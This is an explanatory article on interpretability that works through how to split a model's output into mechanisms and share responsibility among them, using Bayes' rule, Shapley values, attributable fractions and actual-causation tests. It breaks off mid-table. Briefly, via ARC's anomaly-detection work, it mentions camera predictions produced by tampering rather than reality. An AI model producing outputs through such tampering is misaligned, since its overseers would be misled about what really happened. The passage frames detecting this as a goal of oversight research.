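# Splitting a model's prediction into separate mechanisms and assigning responsibility for each instance

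## What does it mean to split a prediction into separate mechanisms?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and shifts the weights a little each time, so that the outputs move closer to the wanted ones. Engineers design this procedure but not the steps by which the trained network gets from an input to an output, and in most cases nobody knows exactly what those steps are. A network can produce the same kind of output by quite different routes, much as a smoke alarm can go off because of a fire or burnt toast. Splitting a prediction into mechanisms means finding out which routes exist, how often the network uses each, and which of them accounts for a given output.

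The networks that researchers study most closely today are language models, which predict how a text continues. Most of them are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each part adds its output to the stream, so at any layer the stream equals the starting representation of the input plus the outputs of all earlier parts.

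At the end the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. If only "yes" and "no" are serious candidates and "yes" has a logit one unit higher, the model gives "yes" a probability of about 73%. Researchers often use ablation to test whether some part of the network matters for such a result. They remove the part, or replace its activations with something uninformative such as an average, and look at how the output changes.

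A regularity is a pattern that holds across many of a model's outputs, such as "the model usually outputs yes here". An instance is one input and the model's output for it. A mechanism is a process inside the model that can produce the regularity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supplied the simplest mathematical version of the subject, often calls a mechanism a "reason".

### One output, several routes

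The circuit C(x) = A(x) or B(x) outputs 1 when at least one of its two parts does. Suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 100, A outputs 1 when x is 30 or less, and B outputs 1 when x is a multiple of 5. The circuit outputs 1 on x = 7 because of A and on x = 65 because of B. On x = 15 both parts output 1, and either would have been enough. This is called overdetermination.

A lookup table with a hundred entries could produce the same 44 ones without containing anything like A or B. The division into mechanisms is therefore a fact about the program that no list of inputs and outputs can determine. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that two trained networks with identical input–output behaviour may compute in very different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts.

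Ablation gets closer to the program, but its results need careful interpretation. Forcing A to 0 flips the output on 7 but not on 65. It also leaves the output unchanged on 15, even though A was active there. When the output does change, this shows that the part matters, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. According to the paper, the sudden silencing disrupted circuits further along and did not isolate the region's own function.

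Paul Christiano's 2022 post for ARC, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, lists several less artificial cases involving language models. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out.) In one case, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, for example by saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model may have written this because it lacks the right answer. Or its activations may contain both the right answer and the information that this character doesn't know it or would lie. The text can be identical either way, so a developer who attributed every such answer to a gap in the model's knowledge would retrain the model to fix stories that have nothing wrong with them.

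Christiano also gives a verbal version of the or-circuit. A user asks whether at least one of two propositions is true, and the model may output "yes" because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true. In another of his examples, a text puts one event at 12:03pm, and the model then puts a second event at 12:04pm. This could reflect an estimate that the events were a minute apart, or equally an estimate that the second event's scheduled time fell almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

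In all these examples the candidate mechanisms are easy to name, but in a real network they seldom are. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way activations, the meaningful units within them and the operations on them are organised to produce a behaviour. They usually describe a mechanism as a circuit in a wider sense than the one above, meaning a part of the network's wiring diagram with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. Hu and colleagues find studies that locate mechanisms in single neurons, learned features, circuits, the geometry of whole populations of neurons, and trajectories over time, and they advise researchers to treat the choice among these as a hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Christiano concedes in ARC's *Can we efficiently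 distinguish different mechanisms?* that it is hard to say what makes two mechanisms distinct. The loose definition, a process that can produce the regularity, is enough for working with probabilities if someone can list the candidate mechanisms.

### Mechanisms, training and inputs

Christiano distinguishes two explanations of why a model produced an output. In his example, a model predicts what several cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show, and it usually predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. The teleological explanation is that training shaped the model to match reality, where diamonds in vaults tend to stay put. The mechanistic explanation is about why the computation done by the finished weights, run on this distribution of inputs, gives this pattern of predictions. Christiano holds that it can leave out the training history because the weights "screen off the training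 process". Two models with identical weights would make the same predictions in the same way, however they were trained.

How and why mechanisms form during training is also worth studying, but it is a different question from how a network produces a given output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that research on the insides of networks has mostly described which mechanisms they have learned, leaving plenty of room for work on their formation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the second, narrower question in its definition of the field, which covers explanations that follow a process from end to end and that evidence can refute.

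Splitting a prediction into mechanisms still requires a distribution of inputs. A mechanism's probability is the share of inputs on which it produces the pattern, and that share can change without any change in the weights. If we draw x only from the numbers 31 to 100, part A of the circuit never outputs 1 and part B outputs 1 on 14 of the 70 numbers, so the circuit outputs 1 on 20% of its inputs, down from 44%.

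Attribution, the assigning of credit for an output, divides along similar lines. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions in one notation. Given a model's output f(x), feature attribution assigns a score φ_i(x) to each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a token, data attribution assigns ψ_j(x) to each training example, and component attribution assigns γ_k(x) to each internal part of the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three share techniques and differ mainly in what receives the credit. For example, all three can work by removal, measuring how the output changes when a word is deleted from the input, the model is retrained without one example, or a neuron is perturbed.

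In the example of the character who answers "Sydney", it still matters whether the credit goes to inputs, training data or mechanisms. Feature attribution might highlight the words "capital" and "Australia", which influence the answer whichever mechanism is at work. Data attribution might find some training texts about Sydney. Neither result would show whether the model lacks the fact or has it and is writing a character who does not know it. Barez and colleagues distinguish both methods from mechanistic explanation. They say input attribution identifies which inputs matter but leaves out the computation between input and output, and training-data attribution credits the behaviour to the data but also leaves out internal computation. They do allow that the distinction blurs when researchers apply the same scoring methods to internal activations.

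Component attribution comes closest to attribution by mechanism, but a component is not the same as a mechanism. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so one neuron may take part in several mechanisms, and a mechanism may involve many neurons. Attribution scores also depend on assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review methods that split an output into a sum of credits for input features. They link disagreements between these methods to the assumptions behind them, such as the reference against which a method measures change, and conclude that the results have meaning only relative to those assumptions. For mechanisms, the most consequential assumption is which mechanisms to list. An analyst who lists three will report three shares, while a colleague who treats two of them as variants of one will report two.

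### The disjoint case

Christiano's 2022 post takes the list as given and asks what follows. An explanation of a regularity need not be a single story, he writes, especially when the model is full of heuristics; there might be a thousand different heuristics that explain why images do not change over time. In the simplest case N mechanisms can produce the pattern, and they are disjoint, which means that no two of them are ever present on the same instance. If they occur with probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_N, the probability of the regularity is

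P = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.

We can then ask how responsible each of the N mechanisms is for a given instance of the pattern. Christiano cautions that "real explanations won't be linearly separable in this way", meaning that they won't break up into a plain sum with one term for each mechanism. He uses the simple case because it gives an idea of what a method could look like and what limits it would run into. He wanted the method to catch predictions that come about for an unusual reason. A later research outline from ARC marks that aim as optional, and the arithmetic does not depend on it.

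Suppose a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "yes" or "no". Three mechanisms can lead to "yes", and the probabilities given here are invented. In reading, the passage contains the answer and the model extracts it (probability 0.60). In recall, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model supplies it from its weights (0.25). In wording, neither source provides the answer, but a certain style of question leads the model to output "yes" (0.03). At most one of these can happen on a given input, so the probabilities add up, and the model outputs "yes" on 88% of inputs.

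Dividing each mechanism's probability by 0.88 gives its average share of the regularity: 68.2% for reading, 28.4% for recall and 3.4% for wording. Out of a thousand "yes" outputs, about 682 will come from reading, 284 from recall and 34 from wording. No single "yes" is 68.2% reading, because the mechanisms are disjoint and exactly one of them was present on each instance. If a researcher can see which one, its responsibility on that instance is 1 and the responsibility of the others is 0. A mechanism's average share is the average of its ones and zeros across all the "yes" outputs.

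ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a deliberately crude example in which a network that predicts camera images has one neuron representing a person in front of the camera. Researchers confirm by experiment that faces appear in the predicted images when the neuron is on, and that it tends to switch on when one would expect a person to be there. Reading that neuron would then distinguish a predicted face that is due to a person from one that is due to tampering with the camera. Christiano does not expect real networks to contain so convenient a neuron. He also treats finding an explanation as separate from checking whether a particular instance falls under it, and he regards finding the explanation as the main technical risk.

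More often there will only be a clue. Let the clue in the "yes" example be a leading question, one that opens with "Isn't it true that", and let such questions make up 10% of the instances of reading, 40% of the instances of recall and 90% of the instances of wording. Write q_k for these likelihoods. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the responsibility of mechanism k as

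r_k = p_k q_k / (p_1 q_1 + … + p_N q_N).

| Mechanism | Probability p | Average share | Likelihood of the clue q | p × q | Responsibility given the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.60 | 68.2% | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 28.4% | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| Wording | 0.03 | 3.4% | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 0.88 | 100% | | 0.187 | 1 (before rounding) |

Reading is more than twice as common as recall overall, but a leading question is four times as likely under recall, so recall ends up more probable. A leading question is most likely under wording, but wording still comes last because it is so rare overall. Statisticians routinely do the same calculation for mixture models, which treat a set of data as a blend from several unlabelled sources. They also call the result responsibility, meaning the posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) that a given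 source produced a given data point.

A responsibility of 0.53 for recall is the confidence that an observer who sees a leading question should have that recall produced the output. It does not mean that recall contributed 53% of the output, because a single mechanism produced all of it. Anyone who named recall on every instance with a leading question would be wrong 47% of the time. Better evidence would move the responsibility towards 0 or 1 without any change in the model. Without a leading question, the responsibilities are 0.78 for reading, 0.22 for recall and 0.004 for wording. Leading questions occur in about 21% of the "yes" outputs, and weighting the two sets of responsibilities by 21% and 79% recovers the average shares of 68.2%, 28.4% and 3.4%.

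Two parts of a transformer really do share the work of a prediction if both raise the logit for "yes", one by 2 units and the other by 1. No further evidence could show that only one of them contributed.

### Disjoint and independent

Two mechanisms that each have a nonzero probability of occurring cannot be both disjoint and independent, although in ordinary speech separate causes are also independent ones. Disjoint mechanisms never occur together, so if one is present, the other must be absent. Mechanisms are independent only if the presence of one does not change the probability of the other.

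Parts A and B of the circuit are independent. A outputs 1 on 30 of the hundred numbers and B on 20. Among the 30 numbers that set off A, 6 are multiples of 5, which is the same one in five as among the full hundred. The probability that at least one part outputs 1 is therefore

0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Plain addition gives 0.5, because it counts the numbers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 twice. If B responded to the numbers from 81 to 100 instead, the two parts would not overlap and 0.5 would be right.

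Adding the probabilities of independent mechanisms is a good approximation when their sum is small. For probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002, the exact figure is 0.004994 and the sum is 0.005, a difference of six inputs in a million. The error is at most half the square of the sum, so a sum of 0.05 is off by no more than 0.00125, but a sum near 1 can be badly off even if every mechanism is rare. For example, Christiano's thousand heuristics could each have a probability of 0.001. If they are disjoint, the total is 1 and the model never predicts that the images change. If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

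Overlap also changes what responsibility has to mean. Of the 44 numbers on which the circuit outputs 1, 24 set off only A and 14 set off only B. For these, one mechanism has responsibility 1 and the other has 0, just as in the disjoint case. The other six, including x = 15, set off both. A researcher who looks inside the circuit on x = 15 can see that both mechanisms are active, which leaves no uncertainty for Bayes' rule to resolve, but still needs a rule for dividing credit for the output between them.

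## How is responsibility shared when several mechanisms act at once?

Game theorists, philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists have all worked on rules for dividing credit among causes that act together. The rules give different answers even for very small circuits, mostly because they measure different things. Two circuits are enough to show this. "A or B" outputs 1 when at least one part does, and "A and B" outputs 1 only when both do. For each circuit, we take an input on which both parts are active.

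### Removing one part

Ablation gives the simplest rule. Write f(S) for the output when only the mechanisms in the set S are on, and N for the set that is on in the actual instance. Then

removal effect of i = f(N) − f(N without i).

A part's removal effect is how much the output drops when we remove that part. In the circuit "A or B", with both parts active, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each gets a credit of 0. In "A and B", removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each gets 1. The credits sum to 0 in the first circuit and 2 in the second, though both circuits output 1. This is not an error, because a removal effect measures whether the output would have been different without the part, which lawyers call the but-for test, and not the part's share of the output.

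A part may have contributed to a prediction even if its removal effect is 0. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablating a network's components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Only testing every combination is certain to find the whole mechanism, and a hundred components have about 10^30 combinations. Mueller suggests an approach that needs fewer tests, which is to switch a component off where it is active and on where it is not. On x = 31, neither part of "A or B" is active, and forcing either one to 1 turns the output to 1. In "A and B", forcing one part to 1 when neither is active changes nothing, but ordinary removal already works for that rule.

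### The Shapley value

A rule that always divides the whole output comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which groups of players earn a joint payoff, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For mechanisms, we switch them on one by one in a random order, credit each with the change in output at the moment it comes on, and average over all orders. With n mechanisms the formula is

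φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets that leave out i. In A or B, the part that comes on first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so on average each gets 1/2. In A and B, the part that comes on last gets 1, and the average is again 1/2. The credits add up to 1 both times, but nobody could tell from them whether either part would have been enough or the output required both.

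*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists properties that make the Shapley value attractive. For example, the credits sum to the total, an input that the function ignores gets none, and inputs that play the same role get equal credit. Supporters often argue for the Shapley value because it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of such properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that analysts compute it in many ways that give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

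The results differ because a mechanism can be "off" in several senses. The figure of 1/2 assumes a baseline of 0. Suppose we instead draw the value of each missing mechanism at random from the usual inputs, where A is active with probability 0.3 and B independently with probability 0.2. With nothing fixed, A or B outputs 1 with probability 0.44. That leaves 0.56 to share, so on x = 15 each part gets 0.28. For A and B, A gets 0.42 and B gets 0.52, because B is active less often and fixing it as active raises the average output more. On x = 7, where A alone sets off A or B, A gets 0.63 and B gets −0.07 for being inactive, although B has no part in the output.

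In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the baseline is the average person, so a person's height and weight get zero credit if both are average, however much the model relies on them. According to *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), analysts commonly fill in missing features at random, conditionally on the features that are present, or by following the causal structure of the data.

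The conditional version can credit features the model does not use. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the function is y² and the input is x = 5, y = 5, which is extremely rare. All other inputs have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. The function does not depend on x, yet x and y each receive 11.25, half the gap between 25 and the average output of 2.5, because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5 and so determines the output. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The conditional version gave credit to seven of its ten features that had no influence on the prediction, whereas a fixed baseline gave them zero.

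According to Sarpong and Commey, forcing a feature to its baseline suits debugging and the search for mechanisms, while conditioning on it suits questions about which features are informative in the data. The two versions agree only if the features are independent. Forcing is the better choice for assigning responsibility among mechanisms, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it can create inputs unlike any the model receives in practice. In the disjoint variant of the circuit, where B responds to the numbers 81 to 100, a method that fixed A at 1 and drew B at random would set both to 1 in a fifth of its samples, a combination that never occurs.

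### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close the outcome came to depending on a cause. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before removing the cause changed the outcome. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

and anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In A or B, we have to switch off B before A matters, so k = 1 and each part has degree 1/2. In A and B, each part matters already, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. Unlike the Shapley value, the degree separates the two circuits, but it does not divide a fixed total.

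Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that this measure misses the difference between the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election. Both have degree 1, though the second shares the credit with 99 others. The Shapley value, with a vote for the opponent as the baseline, gives them 1 and 1/100 respectively.

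The degree of responsibility depends only on the fewest changes needed to make a cause decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a three-player example in which players 1 and 3 are responsible together, and so are players 2 and 3. All three have degree 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. In a game where either pair is enough to win, the Shapley value is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

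Chockler and Halpern also consider a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people degree 1/2. That looks like a slip, because removing either load would have saved the porch, so their definition gives each person degree 1. For such cases they propose a weighted degree, which is the cause's weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of the other things that must change for the outcome to depend on that cause. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, either load would be enough to collapse it, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

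Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given what an agent knows. Suppose ten marksmen fire, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. The responsibilities that Bayes' rule assigns to disjoint mechanisms are expected values in the same sense, calculated after observing the evidence.

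American courts do not always divide responsibility this way. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at once, and either rock alone would have shattered it, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from either of them. A court that wants to compensate the owner does not need shares that sum to 1.

### Shares across a population

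Epidemiologists rarely know which cause produced a particular case of disease, so they usually count cases. The attributable fraction of a cause is the proportion of cases that would disappear without it:

AF_i = [P(outcome) − P(outcome with i removed)] / P(outcome).

A OR B outputs 1 on 44% of inputs. Without A this falls to 20%, so A's fraction is 0.24/0.44, or 54.5%. Without B it falls to 30%, so B's fraction is 31.8%. The remaining 13.6% comes from the six numbers that set off both parts, and it belongs to neither. A AND B outputs 1 on 6% of inputs. Removing either part reduces this to zero, so each has a fraction of 100% and the fractions sum to 200%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* likewise warns that the fractions for several exposures can add up to more than 100%.

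Analysts usually calculate the fraction from survey data with Levin's formula, which *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives as p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1)). Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and RR is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. For A in the or-circuit, p is 0.3 and RR is 1/0.2 = 5, which gives 54.5% again. The formula works here because nothing else differs between inputs with and without A. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* illustrates the error of ignoring that condition with an absurd example, the cot-death risk attributable to Swiss cheese. A researcher with access to a network can instead switch the part off and measure the result directly.

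Assigning responsibility still requires a baseline. For smoking, the natural baseline is a population in which nobody smokes, but body mass index has no natural zero. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* therefore defines the attribution fraction as a comparison between any two settings of the exposure, so its value depends on the reference setting.

Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential and average fractions, which sum to the whole. If we remove A first and then B, A gets 54.5% and B gets the remaining 45.5%. In the opposite order, B gets 31.8% and A gets 68.2%. Averaging over the two orders gives A 61.4% and B 38.6%. These averages are the Shapley values, and we get the same percentages by giving each part half the credit on the six shared numbers and full credit on the numbers where it acts alone.

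*Educational note* explains Kenneth Rothman's 1976 sufficient-cause model. A sufficient cause is a combination of component causes that together make the disease inevitable, and one disease can have many such combinations. Epidemiologists often draw each combination as a pie with the components as slices. If either A or B is enough, there are two pies with one slice each, and if both are needed, there is one pie with two slices. The method in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of pies rather than to single causes, and the weights sum to 100%. When both A and B are needed, the whole 100% would go to the pie that contains them, instead of 100% to each for a sum of 200%.

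*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a related distinction that Greenland and Robins drew between excess and etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped produce the disease, whether or not something else would have produced it anyway. A's excess cases are the numbers that set off A alone, 24 of 44, or 54.5%. Its etiologic cases also include the six shared numbers if A helped produce those outputs, which would raise its share to 68.2%.

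Epidemiologists have disagreed about whether the extra detail is worth having. Charles Poole doubted that redundant causes need explaining "in terms any deeper than those of potential outcomes", which are the outcomes with and without each exposure. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defended the sufficient-cause model against his objections. Potential outcomes carry less information because, as *Unraveling Causality* explains, a person has exactly one pattern of outcomes with and without the exposure but may be at risk from none, one or several sufficient causes. In the circuit, x = 15 and x = 65 have the same pattern with respect to A, although A is active only on 15. This difference hardly matters to a health authority deciding whether to remove A, but it matters to someone who wants to know how a network reached its output.

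### Necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl defined separate probabilities for these two ideas in 1999. Let X be 1 when the cause is present and Y be 1 when the outcome occurs. Write Y_1 for the outcome if we set X to 1 and Y_0 for the outcome if we set X to 0. Then, in the definitions that *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates,

probability of necessity: PN = P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

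probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0),

probability of both: PNS = P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0).

When the cause and the outcome both occurred, PN is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. When neither occurred, PS is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome.

| | A in A or B | B in A or B | A in A and B | B in A and B |
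|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Attributable fraction | 54.5% | 31.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Average attributable fraction | 61.4% | 38.6% | 50% | 50% |

PN and PS together identify the type of circuit, since the parts are perfectly sufficient in A or B and perfectly necessary in A and B. But neither number is a share of responsibility, and neither applies to a single instance whose details we know. A's necessity of 0.8 means that removing A changes the output for 24 of the 30 numbers that activate it, but not for x = 15.

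### Causes that work only some of the time

A noisy-OR is an or-circuit with unreliable parts. When a cause is present, its signal gets through with a certain probability, independently of the other causes, and the effect occurs if at least one signal gets through. Let A have strength 0.9 and B strength 0.5, and let both be present. The effect fails only if both signals fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Three things can lie behind it:

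- Only A's signal gets through, with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 47.4% of the effects.
- Only B's signal gets through, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5.3%.
- Both get through, with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 47.4%.

Suppose mechanisms A and B send independent signals that get through with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and either signal is enough to produce the effect. The effect then has probability 0.95. Removing A lowers this by 0.45, to 0.5, and removing B lowers it by 0.05, to 0.9. These drops equal the probabilities that only A's signal or only B's signal gets through, so they leave unassigned the 0.45 probability that both do. The Shapley value splits that 0.45 evenly, which gives A 71.1% of the responsibility and B 28.9%. A different measure is the probability that each signal got through, given that the effect occurred, which is 94.7% for A and 52.6% for B. These sum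 to more than 100% because both signals often get through together.

These figures assume that the analyst knows how the causes combine. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) derives bounds from the frequencies alone. If no hidden factor influences both cause and outcome, PNS is at least P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) and at most the smaller of P(Y_1 = 1) and P(Y_0 = 0). With B always present, the effect occurs 95% of the time with A and 50% of the time without it, so PNS for A lies between 0.45 and 0.50. Dividing by 0.95 puts A's probability of necessity between 47.4% and 52.6%. It can be above 47.4% only if A sometimes prevents an effect that B would have produced, so if we can rule that out, it is exactly the lower bound. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how partial knowledge of the causal structure can also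 narrow such ranges.

Even exact frequencies don't determine how to divide responsibility between A and B. If the mechanism changes so that A's signal, whenever it gets through, blocks B's, the effect still occurs with probability 0.95 when both causes are present, 0.9 with A alone and 0.5 with B alone. Every removal experiment therefore gives the same results as before. But when both causes are present, A now produces 94.7% of the effects, B produces 5.3%, and the two never produce one together.

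### When one cause forestalls another

Philosophers call this kind of blocking preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered anyway, yet almost everyone would say that she broke it and Billy didn't.

The formula "the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws" can't support that verdict. It treats the two throws alike, so any rule that uses nothing else must treat them alike too. The removal effect gives each throw 0 and the Shapley value gives each 1/2, which credits Billy for a bottle his rock never touched. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, observed that this formula does not distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. They rejected the shortcut of adding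 a variable for whether the bottle shattered "as a result of" a particular throw, because this builds the answer into the model. Instead they added two variables for what happens along the way, SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle):

- SH = 1 if Suzy throws.
- BH = 1 if Billy throws and SH = 0.
- The bottle shatters if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

When both throw, Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1) and Billy's does not (BH = 0). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the simplest version of the resulting test. An event X is a cause of an outcome if both actually happened, if changing X would have prevented the outcome while we hold some set of other variables at their actual values, and if no smaller part of X would pass the same test. If Suzy does not throw and we hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the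 bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

Researchers can run the same test on a network by recording a backup component's activations and holding them fixed while they ablate the main component. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the general idea as modelling causality along one path by holding fixed the variables off that path. Without this step, ablation will miss the main component if the backup compensates fully. Mueller's claim that simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup holds only if the backup compensates partially.

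| Rule | A or B, both active | A and B, both active | Suzy first, Billy second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | Suzy 1/2 or 1, Billy 0 |
| Halpern's modified test | only the pair is a cause | each is a cause | Suzy's throw is a cause, Billy's is not |

Suzy's degree of responsibility is either 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations we allow. If we may imagine that Suzy does not throw and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, her throw is decisive without changing any other variable from its actual value, so her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an analyst might rule this situation out as unreasonable. We then have to imagine that Billy does not throw, and her degree is 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness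 Maps* (2026) also gets 1/2, but while holding BH at 0, meaning that Billy's throw misses. That fits a count of the variables held fixed, whereas Chockler and Halpern count the variables changed.

In hypothetical situations, Halpern's modified test lets other variables be held at their actual values but not set to new ones. The earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition allow some new values, and when either of two events would have been enough for the outcome, they call each one a cause by itself. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified test, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause, but only if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms instead. Halpern does not claim that his version is the right one and says he knows of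 no convincing way to argue that any definition is.

### Which parts to count

The numbers also depend on how the analyst divides the model into mechanisms. Suppose part B of the or-circuit consists of two copies, either of which is enough alone. On x = 15, A's Shapley value and its degree of responsibility both drop from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing about A has changed. If B instead consists of two necessary steps, A's Shapley value rises to 2/3 and each step gets 1/6, while the degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three. A's attributable fraction stays at 54.5% in both cases, but the fractions for B's parts differ. Each copy has a fraction of 0, because the other is enough without it, while each step has B's full 31.8%.

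Tests for actual causes also depend on the choice of variables. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that adding variables to the model changes the result of the older Halpern–Pearl definitions in a case of preemption. Halpern shows the same effect in his own version, using a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. With variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, neither event is a cause by itself. If we add variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", each event becomes a cause. If we instead add a single variable for "match without lightning", and let the fire depend on that and on the lightning, the lightning is the only cause. Halpern considers this sensitivity a merit because the variables express what the analyst cares about.

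The or-circuit behaves the same way. Let D be 1 when B is active and A is not, and write the circuit as A or D. Its output is unchanged on all hundred numbers. On x = 15, A is 1 and D is 0, and under Halpern's test A is now a cause of the output and B plays no part in it.

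## How can mechanisms be defined when a network works with numbers rather than events?

Parts A and B of the or-circuit are either active or inactive, so we could count the inputs on which each one acts. But activations and logits are numbers. If a neuron raises the logit for "yes" by 0.3 on one input and lowers it by 0.1 on the next, we can't describe its effect by the probability that it occurs. ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection restates the problem for such cases. Let f be the model followed by some measurement of its output, so that f(x) is a single real number, such as the logit for "yes". On a training set D, f has a mean E[f] and a variance, which is its average squared deviation from that mean. Given a new input x*, we ask how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever explains the variance of f on D.

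The disjoint case fits this restatement. Let f be 1 when the model outputs "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let T_k be 1 when mechanism k produced the "yes". Then f = T_1 + … + T_N, and a natural measure of each mechanism's share is

share of T_k = Cov(T_k, f) / Var(f).

The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is positive if they tend to be high together. For disjoint mechanisms with total probability P, the numerator is p_k(1 − P) and the denominator is P(1 − P), so the share is p_k/P. Reading, recall and wording get 68.2%, 28.4% and 3.4%, as before. T_k does not have to be 0 or 1, so the formula also works for sums of arbitrary numbers.

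### A function with three terms

The function f = 2u + v + uv has three terms, and we treat each one as a mechanism. The inputs u and v are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term has mean 0, so E[f] = 0. The terms are also uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of their variances, 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

| Term | Variance | Value at u = 0, v = 3 | Value at u = −1, v = 2 | Value at u = 1, v = −1 |
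|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
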